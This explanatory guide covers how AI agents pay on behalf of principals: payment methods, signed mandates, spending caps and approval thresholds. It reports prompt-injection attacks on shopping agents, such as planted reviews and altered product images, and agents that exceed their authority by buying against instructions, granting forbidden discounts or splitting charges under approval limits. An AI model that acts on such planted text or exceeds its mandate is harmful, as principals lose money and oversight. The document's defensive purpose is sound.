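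But attackers can try more than once. The table gives the success rate for one attempt and for several. Opus 4.5's results come from an earlier Gray Swan test, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes. Opus 4.6's come from a system card that VentureBeat examined. The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
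|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, newer test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 4.7% per attempt, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures for Opus 4.5 are lower, probably because some situations are hard to attack with any wording. Even so, attackers who made a hundred attempts usually succeeded at least once.

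A fraudster can also target many agents with a single attempt. The Lisbon review takes the same effort to write whether ten agents read it or ten thousand. If 0.2% of ten thousand agents obeyed it and no other safeguard stopped the payments, twenty would pay €120 each, and the fraudster would collect €2,400. The risk from that page would be small for any one principal, but an assistant that reads hundreds of pages a week faces such risks repeatedly, and its principal cannot know which pages someone has tampered with.

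Principals also have little basis for comparing models' resistance to these attacks. A VentureBeat comparison from spring 2026 found that Anthropic had published attack rates for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A principal should therefore choose a resistant model but plan for it to sometimes follow injected instructions.

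### Filters, separation and lists of payees

Filters and other safeguards around the model can help a lot, but how much depends on their quality. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that had 100 tries in each scenario and combined techniques known to work. With Claude Opus 4.5 and no safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The original safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and improved ones to 1.4%. Filters have the most trouble with text that looks like ordinary marketing, and a filter that checks only text will miss attacks in pictures. Wang and colleagues put a false promotion into the product photo of a 15-can pack of Diet Pepsi and changed nothing else. Agents then chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%.

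Separating the part that reads from the part that pays gives stronger protection, because it doesn't rely on anyone recognising an attack. One model reads the web pages and has no payment tool. It can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the hotel, the dates and the price. Ordinary software checks the form and passes it to the part that pays, which never receives the pages. In the Lisbon example, the review might mislead the reading model, but the form would have no field for a new bank account. The software would take the account from a source that the hotel's guests can't edit.

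The separation works only if the form is the only thing that passes from the reading model to the paying part. Debi and colleagues' system had four agents, including separate ones for shopping, credentials and payment processing. Planted text still got through, because the shopping agent received the sellers' descriptions as free text and ranked the products from them. Debi and colleagues recommend that software outside the model check sensitive actions. Even a strict form can carry a false value. If a seller's text misleads the reading model, the model can enter the wrong hotel at a price within the limit, and the paying part will book it. Separation also makes the system less flexible, since an errand that needs an unexpected field has to stop and wait for a person.

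A list of permitted payees blocks payments to strangers, including the Lisbon fraudster, even if he has fooled the model. The list should identify payees by account or merchant number, because anyone can copy a name, and the agent must not be able to add to it. However, every induced purchase in Wang and colleagues' test was made in a single shop, so a list that included that shop would have allowed them all. Gift cards are a particular weakness, since a thief can spend a card bought from a respectable seller.

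A list of approved payees suits a research assistant that buys from three data vendors, and restricts it little. It suits a personal assistant less well. Groceries and train tickets come from a few regular sellers, but a birthday present may come from anywhere. A large online marketplace also counts as one payee while hosting thousands of sellers the principal has never heard of.

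## Choosing how the agent pays

A list of approved payees protects a principal only if something enforces it. A card issuer can refuse a charge from a shop that isn't on the list, but a bank that receives the right password will normally make the transfer. The payment method determines which hard limits a principal can set, how much of the account the agent can see, and whether the principal can get the money back.

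### Six payment methods

The table runs roughly from the method that gives an agent the most power to the one that gives it the least.

| Method | What the agent can see | What caps the spending | Who can revoke it | Is the payment reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bank login | Balances, past payments, saved payees | The account balance and the bank's transfer limits | The principal, by changing the password; the bank | Seldom |
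| Full card number | Number, expiry date, security code | The card's credit limit, or the bank balance behind it | The issuer, by replacing the card | Often, by refund or card dispute |
| Virtual card for one payment or one seller | A substitute number | A ceiling on that number alone | The principal or the issuer, without replacing the main card | Usually as for the main card |
| Network token for a registered agent | A token in place of the card number | Limits attached to the principal's instruction | The principal, through the agent's provider or the issuer; the network | Usually as for the main card |
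| Prepaid balance | The balance | The money in it, if automatic top-up is off | The principal or the company holding the balance | Depends on that company's terms |
| Stablecoin wallet with a spending rule | The balance and, in a careless set-up, the keys | The rule and the balance | Whoever can change the wallet's rules | Only if the recipient sends the money back |

A shared bank login is the worst choice for almost any agent. It exposes the whole account and weakens the principal's legal position. A legal alert on Mondaq explains that US law presumes a transfer from a consumer's account to be authorised if the consumer gave the agent the login, even when the agent did something the consumer never intended. The consumer generally remains responsible until the bank learns that the permission has ended, unless the bank breached its own security procedures. Businesses can be worse off, because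 they usually have to bear the loss from even an unauthorised payment if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith.

US credit card rules give consumers more protection. A charge still counts as authorised if the agent appeared to have authority, but the cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The seller usually bears the loss.

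If the model can read a full card number, planted text can cause it to type the number into the wrong website, and a thief can then spend up to the card's limit. A virtual card greatly reduces this risk. For the $40 rent dataset, the principal could create a number that only the data vendor can charge, once, up to $40. A thief could do little with that number, and the agent could lose at most $40 even if a web page misled it.

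Virtual cards with tight limits work poorly for some purchases. A supermarket may charge more than the original total after weighing the vegetables, or split one order into two charges, and a single-use card would then block part of a legitimate order. Cancelling a virtual card makes the next subscription charge fail but does not cancel the subscription, so the principal may still owe the money.

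A prepaid balance limits the loss to whatever the principal has put in. Many sellers of data and computing offer one as account credit. Automatic top-up removes this limit, because the agent can then empty the balance repeatedly.

The table orders payment methods by access, but the principal's protection after a mistake doesn't follow the same order. A principal is more likely to recover $50 charged to a credit card than $50 sent from a stablecoin wallet.

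### Card tokens for registered agents

A network token is a substitute card number that a card network issues for a particular use. Visa offers these tokens to agents through Visa Intelligent Commerce, and Mastercard through Agent Pay. Visa's system combines tokenization, authentication, payment instructions and transaction signals, according to The Defiant's *Visa rolls out AI agent shopping infrastructure globally*. A payment through either network goes roughly as follows.

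1. The company that provides the agent registers with the network. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard identifies each agent individually before giving it access.
2. The principal adds a card, and the network issues a token for the agent to use. The agent never needs the real card number.
3. The principal states what to buy and within what limits, and confirms it. Visa uses passkeys for this, which are login keys stored on a phone or computer that the owner typically unlocks with a fingerprint or face.
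4. The agent submits the token at the seller's checkout. Mastercard adds a code that changes with each payment and formats it to fit the ordinary card fields, so that the seller doesn't have to change its software.
5. The network passes the payment to the card issuer, which approves or refuses it. Mastercard's framework can also carry details of the instruction, such as the contents of the basket and the spending limit.

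Sellers also need to recognise these agents, since many sellers block automated visitors. Visa released its Trusted Agent Protocol to help sellers tell verified agents from malicious bots, and Fintech News Singapore describes a Visa registry of verified sellers and agents. Registration establishes whose agent is at the checkout, but not whether it shops well. A registered agent can still follow instructions planted in a review.

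In 2026 the networks turned to recording the principal's instruction. Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. As Mondaq summarises Visa's requirements, the agent's provider has to:

- register with the network;
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction;
- enforce controls that match what the user delegated;
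- keep records, including the details of each transaction.

The provider is responsible for these duties. If it meets them, it will probably avoid fines from the network, but its users can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

On March 5, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a shared record that links the consumer's identity, instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant file, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Mastercard developed it with Google and published the specification for anyone to use. At launch, Mastercard had not yet built it into Agent Pay, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*.

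American Express followed in October with a framework called Intent Intelligence. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes its four stages. Software captures the instruction, such as a seller and a maximum budget, and the customer approves it. The system then creates an identifier and a proof of the instruction. The agent exchanges the proof for a temporary payment credential. The identifier and proof stay with the purchase, so the issuer can compare the purchase with what the customer approved before the agent buys anything. No seller or agent was using the framework when American Express published it.

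For now, each network has its own way of recording an instruction. EMVCo, the technical body that manages the global specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments. Sellers, issuers and networks do not yet routinely share information about what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A principal shouldn't assume that the bank can see a limit typed into an agent's app. It is worth asking the provider whether it has registered with the network and whether the issuer also enforces the limit, because if only the provider's software enforces it, a fault or break-in there could remove it.

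There is little independent evidence on how well these tokens work. Visa's Agentic Ready programme lets banks test agent payments with live cards and real sellers, and Visa reports that every completed transaction in it used passkeys. That shows the method works in practice, but doesn't show how often fraud occurs.

### Paying a web server with x402

Cards suit a $112 pair of shoes better than a two-cent database query, because card processing fees usually include a fixed charge that can be many times more than two cents. x402 is a standard for such small payments. It builds on code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web's basic protocol reserved long before there was an agreed way to use it. For example, a research assistant that needs the current rent for 300 addresses could use x402 to pay a data service two cents for each.

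1. The agent asks the service's server for the first address.
2. The server answers with code 402 and its terms, which include the price, the stablecoin it accepts, the blockchain to use and the address to pay.
3. Payment software outside the model compares the terms with the principal's rules. If they fit, the wallet signs a payment of two cents to that address.
4. The agent sends its request again with the signed payment attached.
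5. The server, or a payment service working for it, checks the signature and collects the money on the blockchain. The server then returns the rent and a receipt.

The agent repeats this for each address and pays $6 in all. It doesn't open an account or give anyone a card number, and the principal doesn't have to sign a contract with a vendor they may use only once.

The server sets the price of each request, though, and could charge two cents for the first and $2 for the last. A total budget of $10 would not stop an occasional $2 charge, so the wallet also needs a limit per request. The server could also take the money and return a wrong figure, and stablecoin payments can't be disputed the way card payments can. Small payments reduce the possible loss, but only while the wallet enforces the limit.

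Some wallets can do so. Davidovic and Tourpe point to ERC-6900, a standard for programmable Ethereum wallets that can also restrict how often an agent pays and to whom. A strict list of recipients would remove much of x402's benefit, which is mainly that an agent can buy from a server it has just found. Blockchain wallets also have their own risks, which a later section covers.

Card companies are competing for the same business. With Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, one request from a person can lead to a series of automatic payments to several providers within a set budget. In Mastercard's example, a delivery agent pays for freight, a loading bay and temporary temperature monitoring as a shipment travels.

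### Who signs what under the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), currently at version 0.2, is a way to prove what the principal authorised. It works with cards and with stablecoins paid through x402. Its mandates depend on digital signatures, which are codes made with a secret key. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the signed text.

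The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and goes to the payment companies. Either kind can be open, with limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, covering one particular basket.

When the principal is away, the purchase takes seven steps.

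1. The agent turns the request into an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. An approval screen shows both to the principal, who confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. Software behind the screen then signs them with the principal's key. In another arrangement, the agent's provider signs them with its own key after the principal has agreed. No language model may control this screen.
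3. The agent looks for the goods and fills a basket. The seller signs a statement of what is in the basket and what it costs.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that basket. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's secret key.
5. The credential provider, a company such as a digital wallet that holds the principal's payment details, receives both payment mandates. It checks the signatures and the limits, and releases a payment token for this purchase.
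6. The seller receives the token and both checkout mandates. It checks the signatures, confirms that the agent approved the basket the seller is about to sell, and tests that basket against the permitted products and sellers.
7. The seller's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket and takes the money. The seller and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the principal is present, the process is shorter. The principal sees the finished basket and signs the closed mandates directly.

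The seller checks the goods and the payment companies check the amount, so the agent doesn't have to tell a shop the most its principal would pay. Neither side can quietly change the terms later. As UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains, the signature on the checkout mandate covers the seller's own signature. (UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol, is Google's standard for the rest of the shopping process.)

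AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats the agent itself as a possible attacker. It assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so ordinary software must carry out every check. Software that meets a limit it doesn't recognise must treat the check as failed. A seller that can't tell whether a basket meets the limits can ask for the principal's direct approval.

The protection against using a mandate twice is weaker. The agent's software must not sign for a second basket under the same open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first was refused. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to. If the software broke the rule on signing, it could use a $120 mandate at two shops and spend $240. A principal should therefore ask whether the credential provider refuses a second use.

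The details may still change. Version 0.2 of AP2 is a pre-release, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body known for its work on passkeys, announced that it would develop standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

### Buying running shoes by mandate

Suppose a principal asks a personal assistant for "running shoes, under $120, by Friday". A shop can't check a mandate worded that way, so the agent has to translate each part into a condition that software can test.

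| Request | What the mandate can contain | Who checks it | What the checks leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Running shoes" | Acceptable product numbers, and a quantity of one | The seller | Whether the shoes fit and suit the way the principal runs |
| "Under $120" | A maximum payment | The credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Whether another shop charges less |
| "By Friday" | A latest date for the payment | The credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | When the shoes arrive |
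| Two shops, proposed by the agent | A list of permitted sellers | The seller and the payment companies | Whether the shop handles returns well |

AP2's product limit is a list of product numbers, with no built-in test for a category such as "running shoes", so the agent has to find some candidates first. It proposes three pairs in the principal's size, and the principal rejects one and approves the other two. Size and colour need no separate check if the shop gives each combination its own number.

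The agent could also leave the list out, since the specification makes such limits optional. The mandate would then allow anything the two shops sell for up to $120, including hiking boots. The principal can take the time to choose the shoes in advance, or leave the choice to the agent and give the seller less to check.

The maximum applies to the whole payment. If the limit is $120, the shoes cost $112 and delivery costs $11, the credential provider refuses the $123 payment, even if the principal meant the limit to cover only the shoes. The limit must also be in the right units. AP2 uses cents, so $120 is written as 12,000, but one example in its documentation has 100.50 in the same field. A developer who entered 12,000 in software that used dollars would set a limit of $12,000.

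On Thursday one of the approved pairs drops to $112 with free delivery. The agent buys it, and every check passes. The shoes arrive on Monday.

The mandate didn't prevent this, because AP2's date limit controls when the payment happens. The seller's signed statement may include its delivery terms, but none of the limits in version 0.2 checks them. Developers can add a limit for the delivery date by defining its format and how software should check it. But a shop whose software doesn't recognise the new limit has to reject the mandate, so the agent could only use shops that support it. Until support is common, the practical way to enforce "by Friday" is to have the user approve the purchase on a screen that shows the promised delivery date.

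### Permission to pay and a good choice

The main objection to mandates is that a valid one shows only that the agent had permission to pay, not that it chose well. Even if the shoes had arrived on time, the principal might have found them too narrow for trail running. The companies that sell these systems accept this point. Mastercard warns that credentials can be "valid, but still misaligned with intent". American Express plans to protect cardholders from charges caused by agents' errors, but according to ABC Money the protection may not cover subjective requests such as "best" or "really nice".

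People rarely state everything they want, even when they try to be precise. Mondaq gives the example of a flight that meets all of a traveller's specifications but leaves only one hour between planes to clear customs and check in the bags again. The traveller would have ruled out such a short connection if asked, but probably didn't think to mention it. Attackers can also exploit what people leave unstated, as Debi and colleagues did in their test with basketball shoes.

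A harder case is a purchase that the user had ruled out. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop records an order through the user's account, the agent's provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used an access permission that the user granted weeks earlier and that was still valid at checkout.

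AP2 partly addresses this, because its records can show which limits the user approved and what each company saw. But Luitel points out that AP2 does not specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records, or how anyone can retrieve them.

AP2's documentation answers the objection. Even if the model chooses badly, the payment companies and the seller enforce the limits, which restricts how bad the result can be. The signed records also leave the parties less to dispute. In the running-shoe case, nobody needs to argue about whether the principal approved that shoe model, that shop or a payment of $112. They still disagree about the late delivery, but the seller's signed terms may help settle that. Without the records, the principal might first have to prove that the agent had any limits at all.

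The reply is convincing about how much money is at risk, as long as the payment companies refuse to accept a mandate more than once. It is less convincing about the choice itself, because a signed mandate can also count against the principal. Someone who approved a list of product numbers without reading it would struggle to argue later that the shoes were never acceptable.

The limits also work only if the agent has no other way to pay. In the shirt example, a payment service that required a mandate would have refused the charge, since the user had never signed one. But if the user's account at the shop had a saved card and the agent could log in, it could buy the shirt without a mandate. A principal who relies on mandates, tokens or virtual cards should remove saved cards from every account the agent can use.

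How much a mandate leaves undecided depends on the purchase. It can describe a repeat order of a shoe almost completely, because the principal already knows that the shoe fits. For the rent dataset, it can identify the vendor, the file and the $40 price, but no field can show that the rents are accurate. The principal may be able to check this only after paying, by comparing the rents with another source.

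## Setting limits and deciding which payments need approval

The principal has to choose a limit before a payment method can enforce it, and decide which payments need a person's approval. Simple arithmetic helps with both decisions, as does knowing how poorly people check requests they see all day.

### From a shopping list to a set of limits

Suppose a small charity asks an agent to arrange a one-day workshop for twenty people. It could set the agent's authority in six steps.

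1. List the purchases the task needs, with a rough price for each. The workshop needs a room ($400), lunch ($300), two train tickets for speakers ($70 each) and printing ($60), which comes to $900.
2. Fix the permitted payees and categories. The charity names two venues, a caterer, the railway company and a print shop, and rules out gift cards and subscriptions.
3. Set caps per payment, per period and in total. The charity allows up to $450 per payment, $500 per day and $1,000 for the whole task, which leaves some room for higher prices.
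4. Set an expiry. The agent's authority ends on the day of the workshop, even if money is left.
5. Choose what needs approval. The charity wants to see the room booking first, because the venue keeps the money if the charity cancels. A person must also approve any payee who isn't on the list.
6. Enforce all of this in software that the model cannot change, and test it. Before the agent starts, the charity tries to make a payment of $451 and checks that the card refuses it.

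Without the price list from the first step, the charity would have had no particular reason to set the total at $1,000 instead of $5,000.

The same steps work for much smaller sums. *The agent-autonomy question is really an authority question*, an article by the consultancy Okoone, gives the example of an agent preparing a competitive analysis. The agent may spend up to $10 on the task and up to $2 with any one provider, and only on research services. It must stop when the authorisation expires and hand over the receipts. Okoone adds that Amazon's AgentCore Payments lets developers set a maximum amount and an expiry time for each spending session and enforces both outside the model, though this description comes from Amazon, which sells the service.

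Both the company deploying an agent and the user can apply such controls. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper, discusses a mistaken purchase by an agent. The company could have prevented it by requiring explicit approval, and the user could have prevented it by not delegating any purchases to the agent.

### How much the agent could lose

An agent's exposure can be written as a formula:

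exposure = the smaller of F and L × T

Here F is the funds available, L is the daily cap and T is the number of days until someone checks. The agent can't spend more than F in total, or more than L on any of the T days.

Suppose an agent can charge $200 a day to a credit card with a high limit, and its principal reads the statement every 30 days. The agent could spend up to $6,000 before the principal notices. If it draws on a $300 prepaid balance instead, it can spend at most $300, however rarely the principal checks.

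To reduce the exposure, the principal has to lower whichever term is smaller. Weekly checks cut the exposure on the credit card to $1,400, but they don't reduce it on the prepaid balance, because the agent could empty that in two days. If the task also has a total cap, the exposure is the smallest of the three figures.

These quantities are easy to underestimate. F includes any overdraft or automatic top-up behind the balance. If two agents each have a $200 daily cap on the same account, L is $400. T runs until someone can stop the payments, so with a single $200 daily cap, a principal who reads the statement after 30 days and takes two more to get the card blocked is exposed to a loss of $6,400. The formula also omits money that the agent promises without paying, such as the sponsorship fee in Davos.

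### Why speed needs its own limit

A daily cap limits the loss, but an agent can use up the whole cap before anyone looks. Suppose a vendor's site charges $40 for a dataset and then returns an error, and the agent retries every five seconds. With a cap of $200 a day, the agent reaches the limit on its fifth payment, 20 seconds after the first. Without the cap, it would spend $28,800 in an hour.

Fast errors can be expensive. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of ordinary trading software with no language model in it. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Orders that reached this server triggered an old function, which kept sending orders because it couldn't tell that the originals had been filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that 212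 customer orders had turned into more than four million trades.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to any software that could block orders. An enforced limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. Instead, Knight's staff had to diagnose the fault while the company lost about $10 million a minute. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

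Few principals could lose money at that rate, but the same remedy works for small sums. The payment software can limit how much the agent spends in an hour or how soon it can pay the same vendor again. If the hourly cap is $40 and the principal reads payment alerts within two hours, the exposure falls from $200 to about $80.

Davidovic and Tourpe blame fast-moving payment errors partly on payment companies that don't slow agents down enough. They also warn that human review isn't enough on its own when failures come quickly or in clusters. An approval step helps with payments that can wait, but it can't keep up with hundreds of requests a minute.

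### When to ask a person

An approval step takes the principal's time on every payment and saves money only on the few that are wrong. Whether it is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- c is the cost of one review, including the reviewer's time and any cost of the delay.
- p is the chance that a payment is wrong.
- d is the chance that the reviewer notices when a payment is wrong.
- u is the share of the sum that the principal cannot recover afterwards.

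Suppose the agent wants to pay x dollars. If the payment is wrong and goes through, the principal loses u·x. A review prevents this loss only if the payment is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability p·d. The review therefore saves p·d·u·x on average, and is worth its cost when that amount is greater than c. In other words, the agent should ask when

x > c / (p·d·u)

The table applies this rule to four cases. All the inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration.

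| Payment | c | p | d | u | Ask above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly recoverable, such as a card purchase | $1 | 2% | 50% | 20% | $500 |
| Irreversible | $1 | 2% | 50% | 100% | $100 |
| Irreversible, with a tired reviewer | $1 | 2% | 10% | 100% | $500 |
| Irreversible, to an unfamiliar payee | $1 | 10% | 50% | 100% | $20 |

A review cost of $1 equals two minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour. It would be higher for an urgent purchase, such as a fare that may rise while the agent waits for an answer. The value of p is the least certain, because there is little evidence on how often agents' purchases go wrong.

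The tired reviewer's threshold rises from $100 to $500 because the review has become less useful, although the payments are as risky as before. An irreversible payment of $400 with a 2% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $8. For $1 of effort, an alert reviewer saves $4 of that, but a tired one saves only 80 cents, which is less than the review costs. The principal should send the reviewer fewer requests, or lower the caps so that unreviewed mistakes cost less.

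### Payments that the formula gets wrong

The formula treats each payment separately, so an agent that has to ask before spending more than $100 can make a $270 purchase without asking by splitting it into three charges of $90. An agent may do this unintentionally. In an example from PYMNTS, an agent told to book a holiday for under $3,000 can accept a non-refundable fare, add insurance and spread the trip over several charges without asking the consumer again. The software should therefore compare the threshold with the running total for the task or payee. It should also count a subscription as the sum of its payments until the principal is likely to cancel it, so a $12 monthly subscription likely to run for a year would count as $144.

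If the principal sets the same approval threshold for every payee, a fraudster can also choose an amount just below it. A lower threshold for unfamiliar payees makes this harder. PYMNTS describes a system called the Legal Context Protocol, which records the terms that a merchant offered and the agent accepted. It holds high-value purchases and unfamiliar ones until a person approves them.

Ruinous losses are a more serious problem because the formula uses averages. Suppose a household has $15,000 in savings, and its agent proposes an irreversible payment of the whole amount. If the chance of a mistake is one in ten thousand and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold is $20,000, so the agent wouldn't ask for approval. The average loss is only $1.50, but the household would lose all its savings if the payment were a mistake. An approval step alone is weak protection, since the reviewer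 may miss the error. The household should keep most of its savings where the agent can't reach them.

The formula also counts only the principal's money. An agent might pay $15, which is below every threshold in the table, for a stranger's home address, and the stranger could come to serious harm. The principal has to block such purchases by category or require approval for them at any price.

### How carefully people approve

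The best evidence on approvals comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. Anthropic has published two sets of figures on how people respond to these requests. The figures cover commands rather than payments, but the reviewer's task is similar.

People may oversee an agent differently as they gain experience with it. Anthropic examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and its public programming interface, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Blockchain News reports that new users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new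 users. They had apparently moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

Watching an agent and interrupting it when it makes a mistake works less well for payments than for code edits, which a programmer can usually undo. A principal who interrupts an agent after an irreversible payment can only prevent the next one, so this style of oversight suits small or refundable purchases.

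The second set of figures measures how well people review permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. Most were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

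The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. If d fell from 17% to 5% for an irreversible payment, with the same c and p as before, the approval threshold would rise from about $294 to $1,000.

People spending their own money may well be more careful than testers with nothing to lose in an artificial environment, and a price and a payee are easier to understand than a programming command. Even so, 13.6% is far below the table's assumed 50%, so a principal shouldn't count on noticing half of all mistakes without testing that assumption.

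Anthropic published these figures to support a change in its product, which now uses an automated check by default instead of asking the user. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, whereas testers blocked only six that it allowed. Simon Willison, who writes a software blog, accepts that the check works better than constant approval requests but points out that it still missed 11%.

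Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each.

An automated check could compare a payment's amount and payee with the principal's instructions without getting tired. It would be worse at judging whether the principal would want a more expensive hotel. It can also miss the same problems as the agent, as the AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop did. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes personally.

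Too many requests, such as one for every carton of milk, can also lead people to switch off approvals altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had either bypassed permission requests at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a broad class of commands.

It may help to ask for approval of a whole plan at once. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read plans before answering, though it doesn't prove that they notice more dangers in them, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. The charity could approve one page showing the room, the caterer and the trains, with prices and cancellation terms. Software would then let through payments that match the page and ask only about those that don't.

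### What developers ask of the model

Developers also train their models to be careful with money. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent and its user to agree on a "scope of autonomy". The scope covers what the agent may try to achieve, how much money and time it may use, and when it must stop and ask.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account, but doesn't mention a budget. Before it books anything, the assistant proposes dates, non-stop flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a total of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether this is right. The user makes one decision about the whole trip. OpenAI warns against asking people to confirm trivial actions, since they may get used to confirming everything.

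Once the user has agreed to a scope, the agent must not exceed it, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope must include a time after which the agent stops. Any agents it delegates work to must keep to the same scope. The agent should treat purchases as side effects, which it should keep to a minimum, and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. It must not pursue computing power, data, credentials or other resources as goals of its own, and it needs explicit authorisation to acquire resources for a task. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sums up the aim for agents as filling in details independently while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

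Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. It lists being "broadly safe" first and defines this as not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. An agent that built up a balance its principal couldn't see or freeze would weaken that oversight, even if it meant to spend the money on the principal's errands.

A model that follows these norms can prevent mistakes that no card limit would catch. For example, it might avoid booking a $95 hotel room in the wrong city, or choose a refundable fare for $5 more. But training only makes good behaviour likely. Andon's agents gave discounts that their instructions forbade, and well-trained models still sometimes act on planted text. OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for the maximum cost and the latest time, so that the platform can enforce and audit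 it rather than relying on the model alone.

### Levels of autonomy

Several frameworks grade how independently an agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role the user plays. It illustrates them with a research task but not with a purchase, so the last column below applies each level to buying a $40 dataset.

| Level | The user's role | What happens with the dataset |
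|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work | The user finds and buys it, with help on request |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | The agent reports the price, and the user decides |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives preferences and feedback | The agent asks what better data is worth to the user, and plans accordingly |
| 4 | Approver, who resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent chooses it and asks only for permission to pay |
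| 5 | Observer, who can read the log or switch the agent off | The agent buys it |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers should choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, and that a capable agent doesn't have to work alone. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator, for example, may safely run all day unsupervised.

They identify rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at level 4. If a user approves everything, the agent works much as it would at level 5, except that it sometimes has to wait. They also note that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. With a threshold in the payment software, the agent doesn't have to judge whether the amount is large enough to need approval.

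*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale from A0 to A4 that treats an agent's independence separately from its permission to act. A2 and A3 correspond to the ladder's "pay after approval" and "pay alone within limits". At A4, the agent can also pass some of its authority to other agents. If it delegates to ten agents with a $100 cap each, they can spend $1,000 between them unless they also share one cap.

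*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Davidovic and Tourpe instead recommend tiers based on the transaction, with a person approving high-value or high-risk transactions. They suggest letting people see the agent's decisions on a dashboard and override them. For companies, they add that waiting for approval can cause harm, because a delayed payment may leave someone short of cash.

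### Raising limits after a good record

A principal has reason to ask for fewer approvals once an agent has worked well for months, because a good record is evidence that p is low, and a lower p raises the approval threshold. Okoone suggests starting a research agent with a small budget and a short list of providers. The organisation can then extend both after tests and real results show that the agent buys useful material at a sensible price.

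It takes many payments to show that an agent's error rate is low. Suppose an agent has made n payments, all correct, and errors occur independently. If the true error rate p were more than about 3/n, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%. (This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.) After 30 correct payments, p could still be about 10%. After 150 it could be 2%, and after 300, 1%. If the other inputs for an irreversible payment stay the same, these error rates give approval thresholds of $20, $100 and $200.

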